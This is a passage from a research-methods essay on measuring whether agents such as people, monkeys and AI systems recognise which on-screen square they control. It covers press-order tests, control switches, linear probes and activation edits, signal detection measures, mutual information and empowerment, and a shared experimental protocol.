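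Researchers can solve this by comparing many rounds. If the player always starts with "right", her first press doesn't reveal which square she controls. Her second press is "right" when she controls the left square and "left" when she controls the right one, so an observer could tell which square is hers from that press alone. She must have learned which square she controls between the two presses. More generally, researchers can calculate how accurately each press predicts the controlled entity. The press at which this accuracy first rises above chance gives the latest point at which identification could have begun. The player may have known earlier but had no reason to act on it, and in the column game she never has a reason to.

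Each press can also be scored for information, which is the expected fall in the entropy of an ideal observer's belief, and for progress, which is how much closer the press brings the agent's own square to the goal. A player who starts the open row with "up" gains 1 bit and loses one step of progress, then makes four presses that each gain 0 bits and one step. The two-phase picture predicts this pattern. A player who starts with "right" also gains 1 bit, but she gains or loses a step at the same time, depending on which square is hers.

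Good play in the trap game already requires finding information first and making progress later, so that pattern isn't enough to support the order claim. An agent that also starts with "up" in the open row, where this takes an extra press on average, seems to identify first out of habit. An agent that starts with "up" only in the trap game behaves as if it weighed the effort of testing against the consequences of a mistake. Researchers could vary the distance to the traps and the value of winning to check that the difference isn't a quirk of one layout.

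### Switching control during play

Another test switches control from square A to square B halfway through a round, without warning. Researchers can count the presses until the agent stops trying to steer A, and then the presses until it starts steering B towards the goal. They should compare both counts with an ideal observer's, because even that observer can't respond immediately. If distractors move at random, A's first move after the switch will match the agent's press by chance in a quarter of rounds.

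An agent might also recover slowly because any surprise confuses it. To test this, researchers can rotate the keys by 90 degrees in some rounds while leaving A under the agent's control. Rotating the keys and switching control to a new square both make the agent's predictions fail, but only the switch requires it to find a different square. An agent that recovers quickly from rotated keys but slowly from a switch has a specific problem with self-identification.

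People can show whether they think they are in control without describing it. *Disrupted Sense of Agency as a State Marker of First-Episode Schizophrenia* used a task in which participants moved a cursor with a joystick through 24 blocks, which alternated between full control and distorted movement. They were told to keep the cursor outside a central area when they alone controlled it, and inside when the experimenter seemed to be interfering. The score was the percentage of time they kept it outside during the blocks with full control. Someone who kept it outside all the time would score 100%, so researchers also need to look at the distorted blocks. Because participants answer by steering the cursor, this task can't show whether people identify what they control before pursuing another goal.

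### Finding a marker and changing it

To test the representation claim, researchers have to look inside the agent. They can start with a linear probe, a simple program that tries to read a fact from a network's internal activity. If g is the list of numbers that describes this activity just before a press, the probe calculates a score for each candidate k:

lₖ = wₖ · g

The dot means the probe multiplies each number in g by the matching weight in wₖ and adds the results. Researchers use some rounds to adjust the weights so that the controlled square gets the highest score, then test the probe on new rounds.

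A probe might succeed by computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the agent's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares its probes with others that receive only the agent's raw observations. In the four-square game, the comparison probe should receive the recent images and key presses, because a single image doesn't show which square the agent controls.

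Even when a probe finds information that the agent does represent, this doesn't show that the agent uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that adds three numbers. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another the sum of all three, and another the third number. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, these units hold 5, 9 and 4. A probe can read the 5 and the 4 perfectly, but the output depends only on the unit that holds 9, so changing the other two units would not affect it.

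*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe on a large network may detect something that merely tends to accompany the target. For example, if the agent presses "up" most of the time, a probe that seems to find "A is mine" might instead find "A has just moved up". Later parts of the network may also never use the information the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed particular kinds of information from a language model and measured the effect on its predictions. How well a probe could read a property wasn't correlated with how much removing it affected the predictions.

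The stronger test is to alter the agent's activity and see whether its plan changes. Bush and colleagues did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes could predict from the agent's activity which way it would later move across each square of the board. They then built 200 levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' weights to the agent's activity to make it plan the long route. The agent solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer of the network they edited, compared with 28% to 34% for random edits of similar size. Edits to the planned route of a box worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

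A similar experiment could test for a marker in the four-square game. Suppose A is above the winning tile, B is below it, and a network that controls A is about to press "down". Researchers replace the activity representing "A is mine" with the activity representing "B is mine". If that activity guides the plan, the network should press "up" instead. The keys still control A, so A will go up and B probably won't. If the network keeps updating on evidence, the marker should switch back to A within a few presses unless the researchers repeat the edit.

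A single changed press could also come from a narrow habit. If the agent uses an explicit marker, the same edit should also change its route, which traps it avoids and, if it can answer questions, which square it names as its own. Even then, the marker would be for the controlled square, and not necessarily for the agent itself.

The edits can also be unreliable. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) evaluates such edits by completeness (how fully they change the intended property) and selectivity (how little they disturb anything else). An edit that also erased the network's information about the winning tile would change its plan for a reason unrelated to self-identification.

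A failed edit is hard to interpret too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers replaced a language model's activity with activity from a situation in which the agent or its goal was in a different place. Replacing one layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, while replacing all the layers always did. The information may be spread across layers, so editing a single layer could miss it. But replacing every layer shows only that the action depends on the network's activity, and doesn't locate a marker.

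*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. A probe could read how settled an agent was on an action, but an edit meant to change the action worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random edit. This is an imperfect example of information that an agent holds but doesn't use, because how settled an agent is and which action it prefers are different properties. More encouragingly, Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, found that object positions can be read from the internal activity of programs trained to predict Breakout and Pong, and that shifting this activity changes the programs' predictions. But an object's position alone doesn't show whether the agent controls it.

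### Sensitivity and bias

When an agent can answer the question "Do you control this one?", signal detection theory separates its sensitivity, how well it distinguishes control from no control, from its bias, how readily it claims control. The hit rate H is how often it answers "yes" when it has control. The false-alarm rate F is how often it answers "yes" when it doesn't. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

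c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is sensitivity and c is bias. The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. An agent with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A second agent with 93% hits and 31% false alarms also has a d′ of about 2, but its c is about −0.5, so it leans towards claiming control. If half the trials involve control, the first agent gets 84% right and the second gets 81%, although they detect control equally well.

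In the experiment by Yon and colleagues, people judging whether they controlled a moving dot had an average sensitivity (d′) of 1.24 and an average bias (c) of −0.71, where a negative c means a bias towards claiming control. Chance resemblances between the movements of the hand and the dot can explain part of this bias, since simulated people with no prior leaning towards claiming control had a c of −0.22.

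Sensitivity (d′) also helps compare games with different numbers of candidates. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, an agent with a d′ of 2 would pick the right candidate 92% of the time from two and 82% from four. Someone who looked only at the percentages might think the agent was less able to identify itself in the second game.

d′ works less well when the agent decides when to answer. Wen and colleagues didn't calculate it for gains and losses of control, because people who pressed the key early had seen less evidence than people who waited. Fixing the number of presses before each question avoids this problem. *New measures of agency from an adaptive sensorimotor task* describes an alternative task in which the computer adjusts the difficulty based on each person's answers. In fewer than 100 trials, the task estimates how much control a person needs before they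 notice it, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

### Mutual information and empowerment

Researchers can also measure the link between actions and movements directly. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, that one variable reveals about another. For the key K that the player presses and the movement Mᵢ of candidate i, it is

I(K; Mᵢ) = Σ p(k, m) × log₂ [p(k, m) ÷ (p(k) × p(m))]

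The sum runs over every combination of key k and movement m. If the player uses all four keys equally often and they always work, the mutual information is 2 bits for her own square and 0 for a distractor that moves at random. If her square moves in the chosen direction 90% of the time and otherwise in one of the other directions at random, it is 1.37 bits. The calculation doesn't require knowing what each key does, so it separates finding the square from learning to steer it.

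Small samples can be misleading, though. Suppose the player presses each key once, and a distractor happens to go up, left, left and right. The calculation gives 1.5 bits for the distractor, although its true value is 0. Shuffling the key presses, as Sun and colleagues did with their signals, shows how much of a value could be due to chance.

Mutual information can also be high without control, as it could be for the rival in the wolf game. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain that measuring causal influence requires intervening on the actions, not just observing them. Researchers could have the player press random keys for a while. The rival would keep moving towards the sheep, and its apparent link with the keys would disappear.

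If the player only ever presses "up", the mutual information is 0 for every square, including her own. Empowerment avoids this by using the best possible way of choosing actions:

Eᵢ = max I(K; Mᵢ)

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information over all the ways of choosing how often to take each action. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chose all of them equally often, the mutual information would be less than a tenth of a bit. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could choose the other action half the time.

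Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. When every action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. A square in the middle of the grid can reach four places with one press, which gives 2 bits. In a corner, two of the keys leave it where it is, so there are three results and 1.58 bits. With two presses in the open, it can reach nine places, which gives 3.17 bits.

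The usual version of empowerment covers everything the agent can sense. To compare candidates, researchers can use what *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls a sensor, which selects the part of the future to measure. If B is a distractor, a sensor that selects only B's position gives 0 bits.

Researchers also have to calculate empowerment separately for each round. If the meanings of the keys change at random between rounds, every key looks equally likely in the pooled data to move the player's square in any direction, so her empowerment over it seems to be 0. Within any one round, her empowerment is 2 bits.

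Empowerment depends on the game, not on what the agent knows about it, so a player who doesn't know which square she controls has as much empowerment over it as one who does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) similarly uses the best way of choosing actions to score a situation, not to predict what a person will do. Researchers can therefore use empowerment to determine the correct answer when they grade an agent's choice. However, a candidate that always copies the controlled square or always moves the opposite way gets the same score as the square itself.

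### Distractors that give nothing away

An agent may identify the right candidate from a clue unrelated to control. For example, if distractors move randomly while the controlled square moves purposefully, the agent can pick out the square by how it moves. Using replays of the agent's own earlier movements as distractors, as Yon and colleagues did, removes this clue. In a game with a goal, the replay should come from a round with the same layout, because a distractor heading for an earlier round's goal would be easy to spot.

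Delaying the cursor's response to the mouse tests whether the agent relies on the two moving at the same time. One version of the game with falling Xs and Os adds a fixed delay of 500 milliseconds, and another adds a random delay. The mouse still controls the cursor in both versions. A fixed delay is predictable, so an agent that can learn new contingencies should improve with practice.

The candidates should look identical and be described identically in any text that a language model receives. If a list of objects always starts with the controlled one, the model can identify it without moving anything. Researchers should shuffle the order, names and starting positions in every round.

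The test is harder when a distractor partly copies the agent, as in Couchman's cursor games. With reliable keys, a single distractor that moves at random makes its first wrong move after 1.3 presses on average, while one that copies the agent 80% of the time takes five. If a distractor copies every press, an agent that has narrowed the choice to that distractor and the entity it controls should be right half the time. If the agent does better, the display must contain a clue that the researchers missed.

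People may also feel that they and someone else both caused an event. *Illusory agency attribution to others performing actions similar to one's own* examines whether people who know they are in control also attribute agency to others who make similar movements. If people have to choose one candidate, their answers can't show this overlap, so it is better to ask about each candidate separately.

### A protocol for people, animals and AI systems

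Smith and colleagues point out that animals can't follow instructions about agency or report having it, so a test they share with people and AI systems has to teach the task through rewards. People and AI systems should learn it the same way, without being told to find the entity they control. The game should also wait for each input, so that slow models and monkeys using joysticks have as much time as fast typists.

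1. **Practice.** The agent plays with a single square until it reliably reaches the goal by short routes. A border surrounds the square, so the agent also learns what the border means.
2. **Finding the square.** Identical distractors appear. The agent plays matched layouts with the border, without it, and with all movements hidden until the end. In some rounds, the border appears only after the fifth press. The layouts include the open row, the trap game and the column game.
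3. **Switching.** In a random quarter of rounds, control passes to another square or the keys rotate.
4. **Choosing.** In another tenth of rounds, the game stops after a fixed number of presses, and the agent earns a reward for selecting the square it controls. It can decline and take a smaller, certain reward instead. These rounds are rare so that the agent doesn't start searching for its square just to answer the question.
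5. **Looking inside.** Researchers record internal activity throughout and train a probe on some of the rounds. Where they safely can, they then alter the activity that the probe identifies.

Before they start, researchers should write down which results would count for and against each claim.

| Claim | Main measurement | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | First press in the open row | The agent tests with "up", although this costs an extra press on average | The agent heads for the goal and turns back if necessary |
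| Dependence | Steps with the border and with movements hidden | The agent does worse when it can't find out which square it controls | The agent does equally well in both conditions |
| Representation | Edits to the activity that the probe identifies | The route, the traps it avoids and its chosen square all change together | The agent plays well, but its choices never follow the edits |

The rounds in which the border appears late are a second test of the claim about order, because an agent that needs to know its square early should do worse in them. For the claim about representation, a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, although the table suggests they are equal, because a failed edit may have missed a marker that exists somewhere else.

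The number of rounds needed depends on how much the scores vary. In the invented example, the agent took an average of 2.5 more steps without the border. If its step count had a standard deviation of five, 200 rounds with the border and 200 without would measure that difference to within about one step. A program can play this many rounds in an afternoon, while a monkey might need several weeks.

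The steps that measure behaviour allow direct comparisons between a person, a monkey and a program, but the final step doesn't. Georgie and colleagues note that researchers can inspect a robot's algorithm but can only approximate the processes behind human behaviour. Researchers can copy a network and edit the same moment of play a thousand times, whereas a brain scan can show at most that information about the controlled square is present. Even if a person and a program got the same scores on every behavioural step, researchers would have much better evidence about whether the program used a marker than about whether the person did.
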